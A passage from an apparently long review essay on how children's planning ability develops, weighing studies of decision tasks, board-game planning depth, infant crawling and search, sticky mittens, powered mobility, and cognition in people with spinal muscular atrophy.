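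In *From Creatures of Habit to Goal-Directed Learners*, Decker, Otto and colleagues (2016) gave the task to 30 children aged 8 to 12, 28 adolescents aged 13 to 17, and 22 adults aged 18 to 25. All three groups tended to repeat rewarded choices. The children showed no model-based choice, the adolescents some, and the adults more.

Ten-year-olds should be able to use a model with two steps, given how 5-year-olds do on the Tower of Hanoi. In *Computational and behavioral markers of model-based decision making in childhood*, Smid, Kool and colleagues (2023) changed the task so that thinking ahead earned more. They found several signs of model-based choice in 85 children aged 5 to 11, including the youngest, and the children used it more as they got older. Unlike adults, the children did not adjust their strategy to suit the situation. Decker's result therefore probably reflects when children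 choose to think ahead more than whether they can.

Petrie and colleagues found something similar in 217 people aged 10 to 32. Participants generally responded more slowly after an unexpected landing, so they had noticed it, but the youngest adolescents used this knowledge less in their choices. The models themselves may also improve with age. *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (Harhen, 2026) reports that children and adolescents formed less detailed representations of an environment's structure than adults did.

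### Planning depth in a board game

The two-step task cannot show whether anyone thinks further than two steps ahead. Ma, Phaneuf and colleagues measured planning further ahead with a game called four-in-a-row, in *Distinct Developmental Trajectories In The Cognitive Components Of Complex Planning*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many to search exhaustively. In the study, 156 people aged 8 to 25 each played 35 games online against computer opponents that got stronger when the player won and weaker when the player lost.

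The researchers then fitted a planning program to each person's moves. The program scores a position using rules of thumb, such as how many pieces are already in a line, explores the most promising continuations, and sometimes leaves out part of the board. The fitted program estimates how many moves ahead the person looks, how good their rules of thumb are, and how often they overlook part of the board.

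Rules of thumb improved most between childhood and early adolescence, while planning depth rose steadily over the whole age range. The rate of oversights did not change with age. Among 8- to 12-year-olds, those with better rules of thumb played better, and depth made no detectable difference. Among 18- to 25-year-olds, those who planned more deeply played better, and rules of thumb made no detectable difference. Children apparently learn to judge a position before they learn to look far ahead. This makes sense if, as in planning until habit, learned values replace the steps that the planner does not simulate.

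Some of the difference in planning between 10-year-olds and 20-year-olds may come from practice, since the older group has had ten more years of games and homework. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used the same game to study expertise. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, said in a New York University announcement that even a fairly modest amount of practice can increase an adult's planning depth (republished by Medical Xpress, 2023).

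### Whether motor planning prepares the way

According to Musculus and colleagues, motor planning reaches the adult level at about age 10, and cognitive planning, which they define as thinking about sequences of actions in advance, does so at about 15. They suggest that cognitive planning may build on motor planning and benefit from improvements in it. In what they call embodied planning, people use what they know about their bodies' abilities to choose a route, and each movement gives them feedback for the next choice. One prediction is that children's cognitive planning might get worse for a while when their bodies change and they have to learn new movements, because moving takes up more of their attention, and then improve once the movements become easy. Musculus and colleagues present no new data, but they propose a climbing-wall task that could test the idea.

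When children develop an ability before they can plan like adults, the order alone is weak evidence that the ability helps them plan. Children also lose their milk teeth before they can plan like adults, but tooth loss isn't thought to help them plan.

The order is also less clear at younger ages. By the review's own figures, children under six are still fairly poor at choosing a grip to suit the next movement. Yet most 4-year-olds already look a move ahead in the Tower of Hanoi, so cognitive planning begins before motor planning matures. Musculus and colleagues could answer that partly developed motor planning is enough for cognitive planning to begin. That is plausible, but then the ages of 10 and 15 no longer support their argument, and they need evidence from much younger children. They do cite a study by Gottwald and colleagues in which infants who controlled their reaching better also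 did better on tests of working memory and self-control. This is only a correlation, and experiments on crawling and object search can test the connection more directly.

Motor planning may also seem to mature before cognitive planning because its tests are easier. The grip task involves two movements, while a tower problem can require five moves. On a harder motor task, 10-year-olds would probably not have matched adults. Some finer measurements already support this. When Domellöf and colleagues tracked people fitting a peg into a hole, adults turned the peg on the way there, while children aged 6 to 10 mostly turned it after they arrived. Alford et al. (2026) review how children plan sequences of hand actions and describe a skill that begins in early childhood and continues to grow throughout development. The age of 15 for cognitive planning is also uncertain, since Ma and colleagues found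 planning depth still rising in late adolescence. McGuckian (2023), in *Development of complex executive function*, notes that researchers often use different tests at different ages, which makes it hard to compare how particular abilities grow.

Brain maturation could produce the same order without either ability helping the other. Planning depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which matures later than the areas that control movement. Petrie and colleagues studied how maturation relates to choice in the putamen, a deeper structure involved in forming habits. Iron builds up there with age, and they used it as an indirect marker of the brain's dopamine system. People who made more model-based choices than others their age had less iron in the putamen. This links planning to the state of the brain, but it doesn't show what caused that state, and experience also shapes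 the brain.

Reliance on the same brain regions could also explain why well-coordinated children often do well on reasoning tests. Chen and Monroy (2026) note in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* that tasks requiring the prefrontal cortex often also activate the cerebellum, which people need for learning motor skills. If coordination and reasoning do share brain regions, a child could be good at both without having learned one from the other.

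Schooling may also contribute to the growth of planning. Between the ages of 6 and 15, most children spend thousands of hours learning to follow instructions and finish work that has several parts. In ordinary comparisons between age groups, the older children have also had more school. *Coding in Primary Grades Boosts Children's Executive Functions* reports benefits from programming lessons in a study whose tests included the Tower of London. Programming lessons involve a lot of planning and very little movement, which suggests that teaching can produce some of the growth in planning.

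Other mental abilities grow over the same years, including children's use of private speech to guide themselves. *A longitudinal study of higher-order thinking skills* (Greiff, Wüstenberg and colleagues, 2015) links working memory and fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) in childhood to better complex problem solving in adolescence. In the four-in-a-row study, fluid reasoning accounted for only part of the increase in planning depth with age.

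Musculus and colleagues cite a study that is better evidence than the order in which children's abilities develop. Ridler and colleagues found that people who had stood and walked earlier as infants had better executive function in their thirties. This compares individuals over time, although early walkers may differ from late walkers in many other ways. Chen and Monroy regard it as an open question whether early motor differences carry through to later thinking. Movement also doesn't always help thinking in the moment. *The Next Step in Developmental Embodiment Research* (Lux, Gredebäck and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Amico and Schaefer in which walking towards the target during a spatial memory task made people of all ages remember less. That fits the prediction that movement can compete with thinking for attention, but not the idea that moving generally improves thinking.

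The age data are therefore equally compatible with motor planning supporting cognitive planning and with the two abilities maturing on separate schedules. Even if Musculus and colleagues are right, the role they describe is closest to what Gottlieb called facilitation. The developmental order does not show that a child who had never planned a movement would be unable to plan.

### Plans that last longer than a test

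The main gap in this research is evidence about planning over weeks or months. Most of these tasks last seconds or minutes, and the experimenter supplies the goal and the materials. They don't show whether a 14-year-old can start revising in February for an exam in June, remember in April which topics she skipped, and rework her timetable after a week of flu. Someone who looks five moves ahead in a game might still forget to start revising. In the New York University announcement, Wei Ji Ma said that researchers need to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life.

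Ma and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from questionnaires that participants filled in after the games, about how much they thought about the future and how impulsively they made choices in daily life. Older participants reported thinking about the future more and, to a lesser extent, choosing less impulsively. But after controlling for age, the researchers detected no relationship between either self-report and planning depth or any other measure from the game.

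This could mean that thinking several moves ahead and working towards a distant goal are separate abilities that both happen to grow during adolescence. The questionnaires may also be poor measures, since teenagers may misjudge themselves, and the study may have been too small to detect a weak relation. In any case, questionnaires about the future don't measure whether people carry out their plans.

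Records of real plans would also be hard to interpret, because adolescents rarely carry out long plans alone. Teachers set intermediate deadlines, and parents ask how the coursework is going. If a 15-year-old hands in a six-month project on time, she may have planned it well, or adults may have done much of the planning for her.

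## Studies that change or compare how infants move

Comparing children of different ages does not settle whether moving about helps them learn to plan. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing infants of the same age who move in different ways, or by changing how much an infant or young animal moves. Most of these studies measure abilities that appear long before planning does, such as noticing a drop-off or finding a hidden toy. Even good evidence that movement affects these abilities can therefore be weak evidence that it affects planning.

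### The kitten carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and then put them, two at a time, into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other along in a carrier. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. Engineers can use this yoked design with machine learners too, by letting one learner act and giving a second the same input without control over it.

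Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a table with a transparent top. A solid-looking surface lies just under the top on one side and far below it on the other, so the second side looks like a drop. Only the kittens that had walked treated the two sides differently. Held and Hein concluded that animals need to produce their own movements to develop normal visual skills.

One objection was that riding might have made the kittens unresponsive to anything they saw. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe how Held's team answered this by letting each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The same kitten later coped with the cliff when it used the "walking" eye but failed when it used the "riding" eye. A generally unresponsive kitten would have failed with both. In another follow-up, kittens that rode first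 and walked later did learn to stretch out their paws towards an approaching surface, but they took longer than usual.

Other researchers found the original result hard to replicate. Richard Walk, who had helped develop the visual cliff, suspected that the riding kittens were just not paying attention. He and his colleagues gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, although they had not walked. Kittens that had seen as much light but had less to interest them could not tell the two sides apart.

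A defender of Held could say that watching a toy car is also an activity, since the kitten moves its head and chooses where to look. Bermejo and colleagues take roughly this view, arguing that activity comes in degrees and depends on who starts, controls and monitors a movement. That seems reasonable, but it makes the requirement for activity much easier to meet. If following a toy car with the eyes is enough, the experiment no longer supports the claim that an animal has to learn by walking.

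*Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that the riding kittens may have seen the drop but not learned which movements to make in response. Either way, a kitten on the cliff only has to react to what is in front of it, so the experiment does not test planning.

### Crawling and hidden toys

Researchers cannot raise babies in the dark for an experiment, so they have relied on differences in when healthy babies start to crawl. Many of their studies use the A-not-B task. An experimenter hides a toy in one of two places, A and B. The toy is hidden at A for the first few rounds, and the infant is allowed to find it. The experimenter then hides it at B while the infant watches, and makes the infant wait a few seconds before searching. Infants of eight or nine months often search at A again, and they make this mistake more often after a longer wait.

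To search at B, an infant has to remember where the toy went and resist repeating a reach that has just worked. Both abilities are early forms of executive function, so the task measures some of the abilities that planning requires. It doesn't measure planning itself, because the infant can get the toy with a single reach and doesn't have to work out a sequence of actions.

Kermoian and Campos gave this task to infants who were all 8.5 months old. Anderson and colleagues report that, after a 3-second delay, 76% of the infants with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling on hands and knees or moving in a wheeled walker searched correctly, compared with 13% of those who had never moved about by themselves.

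Infants who crawl early might also have brains that mature early, which would improve their searching whether or not they crawled. The success of the infants in walkers is harder to attribute to early maturation, because their parents, not their own motor development, had made them mobile. However, parents who buy walkers may differ from other parents in ways that affect the results. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* describes a similar study of infants aged 7.5 months, in which those with longer experience of moving did better. Infants with less than four weeks' experience did no better than infants with none, which suggests that infants learn something gradually from moving about.

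Surprisingly, Kermoian and Campos found that infants who crawled on their bellies searched no better than infants who could not crawl at all, even though some had been crawling for nine weeks. Their explanation was that belly crawling takes so much effort that an infant has little attention left for the surroundings. This may be right, but the result could also arise because a belly crawler of 8.5 months is less mature than an infant of the same age who already crawls on hands and knees.

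Bai and Bertenthal tested infants aged 33 weeks. They hid an object under one of two cups of different colours, and then either moved the infant round to the opposite side of the table or turned the table. On the first trial after infants changed sides, those who crawled on hands and knees found the object 72% of the time, compared with 30% for belly crawlers and 25% for infants who could not crawl. When the researchers turned the table instead, the three groups did equally well.

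Greater maturity alone would probably have helped the crawlers in both versions. They seem to have learned something specific about how an object's position changes when the infant moves. This strengthens the case for learning through movement but makes a broad effect on planning less likely, since the benefit did not extend even to a turning table. The result for belly crawlers is less informative than it looks, because they had been crawling for an average of only 2.7 weeks, compared with 7.2 weeks for the hands-and-knees crawlers.

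### Infants who crawl late

Researchers can also separate experience from age by studying infants who start crawling late. Anderson and colleagues cite data that Tao and Dong collected in Beijing, where city infants started crawling about two to four months later than North American infants because of their surroundings and culture. The Beijing infants did badly on the A-not-B task at first, then improved as they gained experience of moving, whatever age they had started at, as expected if experience matters more than age. The data are unpublished, however, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

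Campos and colleagues followed seven infants with spina bifida, a condition in which the spine and spinal cord don't form properly. All seven learned to crawl, at ages from 8.5 to 13.5 months, unlike many children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), a genetic disease that weakens muscles. The researchers tested the infants every month by hiding a toy in one of two places, always the same one. The infants found it on 14% of trials before they could crawl and on 64% afterwards.

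The improvement was large, and it came after the infants began to crawl, even though they did so at different ages. However, they also got older during the study and practiced the test repeatedly. Spina bifida can affect the brain as well as the legs, so whatever delayed an infant's crawling may also have delayed its searching. Because the toy never changed places, the task did not require infants to suppress an old response, which is the part of the A-not-B task most relevant to executive function.

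### What crawling might teach

Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways that crawling could help infants search. An infant who stays in one place can remember that a toy is "on my left", but an infant who crawls has to remember where the toy is in the room. Crawlers may also learn to pay closer attention to hiding places, or get better at understanding what other people intend. Topál and colleagues found that infants make far fewer A-not-B errors when the experimenter communicates with them less, so some infants may search in the wrong place because they misunderstand what the experimenter intends.

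The suggestion most directly about planning is that crawling is itself a long task made up of small steps. To reach a toy across the room, an infant has to move four limbs in turn, many times over, and keep the toy in mind for much longer than it would take to reach for one nearby. If this practice carries over to other tasks, crawling could help infants learn to keep to a goal.

A study by Herbert and colleagues gives this idea some indirect support. They showed 9-month-olds an action with a toy and tested them a day later. Crawlers and non-crawlers repeated the action when the toy and the room were the same, but crawlers were more likely to repeat it when the toy and the room were different. This is relevant to planning because a planner needs to use old memories in new situations. However, the infants already differed in how they moved, so the study can't show that crawling caused the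 difference in their responses. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has confirmed any of their proposed mechanisms for search.

Two experiments with wheelchairs help show which part of moving around matters. Foreman and colleagues tested how well children aged four to six could find objects in a large room. Some of the children had first walked around it by themselves, and others had walked with an experimenter leading them. The rest had sat in a wheelchair while an experimenter pushed them, either along a route the experimenter chose or wherever the child said to go. The children who walked by themselves and those who gave directions from the wheelchair did best. Choosing where to go helped, and walking rather than being pushed made no obvious difference.

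Held's team got a different result with adults who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those who sat in a wheelchair did not, even when they controlled it themselves. The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Recalibrating one's walking probably requires walking, while learning where things are may only require deciding where to look next. Scheduling a building project is more like learning where things are. But the children in Foreman's study already had years of experience moving around, so the study does not show that such experience is unnecessary.

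Movement can also help an infant during a task without any lasting effect on what the infant knows. *Enhanced Steering and Drive Adaptations of Modified Ride-On Toy Cars* cites an experiment by Benson and Užgiris in which infants found a hidden object more often when they went to it themselves than when an adult carried them. An infant moving toward an object has a reason to keep watching it, which may explain the difference. The result does not show that past movement makes an infant a better planner.

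### Giving infants a vehicle

The best way to find out whether movement causes a change is to choose at random which infants get to experience it. Researchers have done this with infants who cannot yet crawl, using a small motorised vehicle that the infant drives forward by pulling a brightly coloured joystick. Infants in the comparison group get no driving experience.

Uchiyama and colleagues tested infants in a "moving room", a small enclosure with patterned walls that slide back and forth while the infant sits still. The sliding walls can make a person feel that they are moving, as a passenger in a stationary train can feel it move when the next train pulls out. Infants who had driven the vehicle adjusted their posture to the movement of the side walls more than infants who had not. They also showed more negative emotion, as though they felt they were losing their balance.

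Dahl and colleagues connected this to fear of heights. Infants don't usually become wary of a drop until they have been crawling for some weeks, although they can perceive depth well before that. The researchers again let some infants drive, then measured each infant's heart rate while lowering it towards the deep and shallow sides of a visual cliff. Heart rate differed more between the two sides in infants who had driven. Statistical analysis suggested that driving made infants warier only by making them more sensitive to the moving walls. Near a drop, an infant sees little close by that shows how its body is moving, and it may feel unsteady if it has come to rely on that information.

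These trials are much stronger evidence of causation than comparisons between crawlers and non-crawlers. They also show that the infant doesn't have to crawl, since the vehicle's motor did nearly all the work of moving the infant. Some infants didn't need the vehicle either. In the group that had not driven, infants who were more sensitive to the moving walls also showed more signs of wariness. In Gottlieb's terms, self-produced movement can induce these changes, but other things can too.

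Balance and wariness of heights do not involve planning, however. Object search is a little closer to planning, but in 2013 Anderson, Campos and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that movement causes infants to search better. They said trials with the vehicle were under way, but those trials do not seem to have settled the matter. In *Toward a Causal Science of Early Play?*, Serino and Ossmy (2025) still rely on Kermoian and Campos's comparison and the spina bifida study for the link between movement and search, and none of the training experiments they describe tests it. A 2026 review by Chen and Monroy does not mention such a trial either.

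Chen and Monroy describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 30 six-month-olds who could not yet move about either to practise in a wheeled walker or to a control group. After practising, the infants were better at telling an object from its mirror image than they had been before, and better than the control group. This is good evidence that movement can improve an infant's understanding of shapes in space. But the infants did not have to choose any action to reach a goal, let alone a series of actions.

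### Powered mobility for children with disabilities

Vehicles of this kind could make a bigger difference to children who would otherwise hardly move by themselves. In *Promoting agency and communication through powered mobility*, Gijbels, Ingraham and colleagues (2026) studied ten toddlers with motor disabilities, aged 14 to 31 months. Each child came to the laboratory for 11 or 12 play sessions and drove a small joystick vehicle around a room full of toys. Before and after the sessions, a physiotherapist gave the children the Bayley scales, a standard test of early development.

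On the Bayley cognitive scale, where 10 is average for a child's age, the toddlers started with a mean score of 3.0 and gained 1.4 points. Their understanding of words improved by 0.9 points on a similar scale. Because these scores are adjusted for age, a child who developed at the usual rate would have gained no points.

The study had no control group, as Gijbels and colleagues acknowledge. The children drove, but they also spent hours with interesting toys and attentive adults, and they had taken the same test a few months earlier. Any of these could have raised their scores. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers made 14 comparisons of Bayley scores and used one-tailed tests, which can detect only improvement. The cognitive gain had a p-value of 0.025, which would have been about 0.05 in a two-tailed test. Gijbels and colleagues also cite a 16-week trial by Feldner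 and colleagues in which the Bayley scores of young children with cerebral palsy rose with powered mobility. However, a general test of cognition is a poor measure of whether a child is learning to plan.

*A Single-Button Mobility Platform for Cause–Effect Learning in Children with Cerebral Palsy* (Molina-Cantero, Biscarri-Triviño and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Seville that had a better comparison but far too few children. The researchers randomly assigned four children aged 5 to 10 to two groups. Two children pressed a button to move their wheelchairs for 30 seconds at a time, and the other two pressed a button to restart a video that kept pausing. Both groups could therefore learn that pressing a button has an effect, but only the first group moved through space.

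This is almost exactly the comparison needed to inform the debate about digital agents. But with only two children in each group, the researchers could draw no firm conclusion about learning. They estimated that only about 32 children in the city would have been eligible, which helps explain why trials in this field are so small. The task was also very simple. To press a button when something stops, a child has to link a cause with its effect but does not have to plan.

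### Sticky mittens

Other researchers have tried to give infants early experience of handling objects. Most three-month-olds can't yet reach for a toy and pick it up. In 2002 Needham and colleagues put Velcro-covered mittens on infants of about this age and gave them toys that stuck to the mittens when touched. Parents played with their infants this way for about ten minutes a day over two weeks. Afterwards, the trained infants reached for objects an average of seven times in four minutes, compared with five times for untrained infants.

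Libertus and Needham then added a comparison group of infants whose parents moved the toys for them. Infants with sticky mittens went from spending 12% of the test reaching and grasping to spending 30%, while those who only watched and felt the toys went from 5% to 12%. The mittens group's larger gain may not show an advantage for acting over watching, because, as van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) point out in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, that group was already reaching more than twice as much before the training. In relative terms, the two groups improved about equally, to roughly two and a half times their starting levels.

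The same infants took part in a follow-up at 15 months. Those who had trained with sticky mittens held a new toy for 56% of a play session, compared with 32% for those who had watched. This could be a lasting effect of two weeks' training, or the mittens group may have been keener to reach from the start.

Later results were mixed. Wiesen, Watkins and Needham (2016), in *Active Motor Training Has Long-term Effects on Infants’ Object Exploration*, randomly assigned 32 infants to sticky or ordinary mittens. They found no difference in how the two groups explored a toy immediately after training. Two months later, infants from the sticky group held the toy in both hands for about 16 seconds of a 30-second test, compared with about 6 seconds for the other group. Williams and colleagues used a modified procedure and found that infants who practised without stickiness reached more than those whose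 toys stuck to them.

Partly because of these inconsistencies, van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in Sweden, *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*. They preregistered their predictions and methods, recording them before collecting data so that they could not adjust them to suit the results. They randomly assigned 96 three-month-olds to sticky mittens, to watching a parent move toys, or to no training. Sensors on the infants' hands tracked their movements.

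The mittens did not improve reaching. In the task with sensors, the total number of reaches rose from 83 to 124 over the two weeks in the mittens group, and from 84 to 133 in the group with no training. Infants of this age apparently get better at reaching quickly enough without help. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure, because one of the researchers, Klaus Libertus, had also worked on the earlier studies with positive results. However, the published comparison covers only the period immediately after training, so it does not exclude a later benefit like the one Wiesen and colleagues reported.

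The evidence is better for an effect on how infants see other people's actions. Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds 200 seconds of practice with sticky mittens, then repeatedly showed them a person reaching for one of two toys until they lost interest. The toys then swapped places. Infants who had practised looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, which suggests they had noticed a change of goal. Infants without practice did not look longer. Gerson and Woodward replicated this finding using a yoked control group that had only watched, but the effect disappeared when the test used different toys from the training.

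Infants who recognise what another person wants have some idea of a goal, and people need that idea to plan together. But the infants in these experiments only watch and don't have to plan anything. Even if every positive result with sticky mittens held up, the results would be about reaching, handling toys or understanding a single action by someone else.

### Early walking and later executive function

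To connect infant movement with planning more directly, researchers have to wait until the infants grow up. Ridler and colleagues, for example, found a link between early walking and adult executive function. But according to Anderson and colleagues, studies in the 1930s failed to show that infants with advanced motor skills became more intelligent, and many psychologists then lost interest in movement. Anderson and colleagues think the question was too broad, because each kind of movement should affect particular abilities rather than intelligence in general. If so, the age of walking may not predict anything as broad as executive function either.

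Serino and Ossmy reach a similar view of the more recent literature. They think physical play probably helps children develop executive function, but emphasise that most of the evidence is correlational. For example, parents who encourage their infants to build with blocks may also talk to them more, and a persistent infant may both practise walking more and later concentrate better at school.

Genes are another possible shared cause. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, which combines data on 70,560 infants of European ancestry, attributes about 24% of the variation in walking age to common genetic variants. Sibling comparisons indicate that the variants' predictive power comes mostly from the child's own genes rather than from differences between families. Walking age therefore partly reflects how an infant's brain and body are developing anyway.

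Some of the same variants are related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which often involves problems with executive function. Unexpectedly, variants associated with later walking tend to go with a lower risk of ADHD. *Developmental milestones in early childhood and genetic liability to neurodevelopmental disorders* similarly reports that, among 25,699 Norwegian children, those with a higher genetic risk of ADHD walked slightly earlier. Temperament may partly explain this. *Genome-wide association studies of infant and toddler temperament* reports a genetic correlation of −0.53 between later walking and how active a child is, so naturally active infants may walk sooner and later find it harder to sit still.

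This genetic overlap does not explain Ridler's result, because if anything it should make early walkers slightly worse at executive function. It could have hidden part of a real benefit of walking early. But it shows that the age of walking and later self-control can be related for reasons other than what a child learns by walking. Other shared causes, such as a difficult birth or a long illness, could produce the pattern Ridler found by both delaying walking and impairing executive function.

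Researchers could also study children whose movement was delayed by something other than genes or illness. Chen and Monroy describe such a group in Tajikistan, where many infants spend long periods in a *gahvora*, a cradle that severely restricts movement. The 269 infants in one study sat, crawled and walked later than international standards. Yet by age four or five, Tajik children had motor skills comparable with those of children in the United States. The comparison did not cover planning, but researchers could give planning tests to older children with the same upbringing. If those children planned as well as others, a delay of some months in moving about would seem to do no lasting harm to planning.

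Experiments with older children can change their activities and measure executive function directly. Serino and Ossmy describe one by Veraksa and colleagues, who assigned children aged four and five to role play, board games or digital games twice a week for seven weeks. Compared with no extra play, digital games improved every measure of executive function, board games improved all but one, and role play had less consistent benefits. Role play usually involves the most bodily movement of the three and digital games the least. The results suggest that by the age of four, children can improve executive function by practising on a screen. They can't show that it develops without bodily experience, because all of these children had been moving about for years.

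## People who grew up with little movement or little language

Most of the infant studies compare group averages, which is a poor way to find out whether an experience is necessary. If crawlers search better than non-crawlers on average, some non-crawlers may still search very well, and even one would show that an infant can learn to search without crawling. Similarly, an adult who plans normally but never had a particular bodily experience would show that people can learn to plan without it.

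A person who grew up with little movement or little language and can still plan over long horizons shows that such planning doesn't require the missing experience, but only if the person really missed it and really can plan. Poor planning doesn't show that the experience is necessary. Someone who hardly moved as a child and plans badly as an adult may have a brain injury, may have missed years of school, or may have taken a test that required quick hands.

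Some of the best-studied people who grew up with little movement have spinal muscular atrophy (SMA). People with SMA lack a working copy of the gene for SMN, a protein that keeps motor neurons alive. As these nerve cells die, the muscles they control waste away, but the senses work normally. Doctors classify patients by the most advanced motor milestone they reach. Without treatment, children with type I never sit, and most die before they are two. Those with type II sit but never walk, and those with type III learn to walk but may later need a wheelchair. Since 2016, new drugs have allowed many children with type I to live longer and move more.

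### Toddlers who had never crawled or walked

*Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* summarises three small experiments in which the French psychologists Rivière and Lécuyer studied toddlers with type II spinal muscular atrophy. None of the children had ever crawled, walked or driven a motorised wheelchair.

An experimenter hid a toy in one of three cups on a tray while 12 children who had grown up with little movement watched. Their average age was 30 months. The experimenter then turned the tray halfway round and let them search, and they did as well as healthy children of the same age. This is not very surprising, because infants who could not crawl also did as well as crawlers when Bai and Bertenthal turned the table. The children were also well past the age at which crawling seems to matter most, so they could have learned to search later than other children and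 then caught up. That would fit the view that movement helps the ability develop but isn't necessary for it.

In another experiment, 14 children with an average age of 29 months had to work out which of three cloths a toy was under, after an experimenter had moved it out of sight. Healthy toddlers often search under the wrong cloth, and the children with SMA did significantly better. Rivière and Lécuyer thought the children with SMA paid closer attention. They took longer than the others to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second, which weak muscles alone would not explain.

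Weak muscles may still have helped the children with SMA score well. In *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a review of nine studies, Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019) point out that a child who cannot reach quickly is less likely to grab at the wrong cloth on impulse. When Rivière and Lécuyer put small weights on the arms of healthy toddlers, the toddlers made fewer of these mistakes. If slow arms improve the score, the children with SMA may not have reasoned better, and their slowness could even have hidden slightly weaker reasoning.

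The remaining experiment used 22 pictures to test how well twelve children, with an average age of 33 months, understood and produced French words for spatial relations. They understood the words as well as healthy children did, and they were better at producing "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find hard. A child who cannot fetch a toy has to get an adult to do it, and words like these help the child say where it is. Getting an adult to fetch a toy is also a simple plan, even though the adult carries it out.

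*Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* concludes that moving about is neither necessary nor sufficient for these spatial skills, but cautions that the brains of children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) may develop differently from those of other children. This possible difference is a good reason not to use these children to explain ordinary development. It matters less to whether moving about is necessary, because children who reached the same ability by a different route would still show that such a route exists. Like the search tasks for infants, these experiments show little about planning.

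### Older children and adults

Before any drug for spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) was available, von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 patients aged 6 to 18. Eighteen had type I, 58 had type II and 20 had type III. They averaged 109.6 on Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, compared with a population average of 100 (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026, *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, a review of 23 studies). Scores did not differ between the three types. Adolescents with SMA had higher verbal intelligence than healthy adolescents, and von Gontard's team suggested that those with SMA had made up for their physical limitations by acquiring knowledge.

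The sample was far from complete because, as Polido and colleagues note, 128 of the 261 patients in the group it came from had died, mostly from type I. Some of the surviving type I patients were borderline cases who might equally have been classed as type II. The averages are therefore weak evidence about the most severely affected children, but they do suggest that many people who never walked can reason normally. Reasoning is not the same as planning, though, and in the four-in-a-row study it accounted for only part of the growth in planning depth.

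Executive function is closer to what a planner needs. Mix, Schreiber-Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function*, tested it in German adults with a screening test for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), another disease of the motor neurons. The test suits people with weak hands, and its tasks include repeating digits backwards and completing sentences with words that don't fit. The 29 patients who took it did as well as 19 healthy people. About half the patients in the study had type II. Their median executive score was 40.5 out of 48, compared with 38 for those with type III, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

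Among the 25 patients whose movement the researchers also measured, those with weaker movement tended to have better executive function (Kendall's tau = −0.36). In a randomly chosen pair of these patients, the one with weaker movement had the better executive score about two times in three. Mix and colleagues suggest that people who lose movement early adapt by relying more on flexible thinking and problem solving.

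That explanation goes further than the data. The p-value was 0.018, but the researchers tested five abilities for a relationship with movement. If the tests were independent and no relationships existed, at least one would give a result this strong about 9% of the time. If early adaptation is the cause, the age at which the disease began should matter, but it was not related to executive function. The study also found no difference between patients and healthy people, but Mix and colleagues planned it to detect a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller deficit.

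*Cognitive Performance of Patients with Adult 5q-Spinal Muscular Atrophy* compares 34 adults with SMA to 34 with ALS, which usually begins well into adulthood. The adults with SMA did better on memory, language and executive function. This is weak evidence about how movement affects cognition because ALS can damage brain areas that support executive function.

None of these tests involves a plan that lasts for months, but Mix and colleagues also recorded their patients' years of education, which had a median of 16 and a maximum of 26. People rarely get that far without preparing for exams well in advance and finishing long pieces of work, though teachers and parents may have helped with the planning. The figures don't separate the patients who never walked from those who did.

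### Evidence of impairment

Other researchers have found deficits, although not always in the people who had moved least. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive impairment in Chinese adult patients with type III spinal muscular atrophy*, compared 22 untreated patients with 20 healthy people. One test used colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in green. The mismatch delayed the patients about 60% more than it delayed the healthy group. The patients also made more errors in a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, but they repeated digits backwards about as well as the healthy group.

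Patients who could still walk did better on parts of the card-sorting game than those who could not, and Hu and colleagues suggest that muscle weakness may hinder thinking by preventing people from exploring. But people with type III walk as children, and the disease had begun at a median age of 11 and a half in this group. Most of them had moved normally for years, so a lack of movement in infancy cannot explain their difficulties. The patients who could no longer walk also had much less education, a median of 9 years compared with 16. As a group, the patients were more anxious and depressed than the healthy people, and those with more of these symptoms tended to do worse on two of the executive tests.

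A study of adults with type II spinal muscular atrophy is harder to dismiss. In *Cognitive Impairment in Adult Patients with 5q-Associated Spinal Muscular Atrophy*, Kizina, Akkaya and colleagues (2021) gave a full intelligence test to 33 patients, 15 of whom had type II. Those 15 averaged about 91 for perceptual reasoning and 90 for working memory, against a population average of 100. Perceptual reasoning includes a timed block puzzle, so weak hands may have lowered that score. But the working-memory tests use spoken digits and sums, and a planner needs working memory to keep several steps in mind.

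Working memory scores varied a lot around the average. If they followed a bell curve with the spread that Kizina and colleagues report, about three of the 15 were above the population average despite never having walked. A childhood with little movement might therefore make good working memory less common, but not impossible. Even the claim that it is less common is uncertain, because Buchignani and colleagues found lower working memory in children with type III than in children with type II, the opposite of what we would expect if learning to walk improved working memory.

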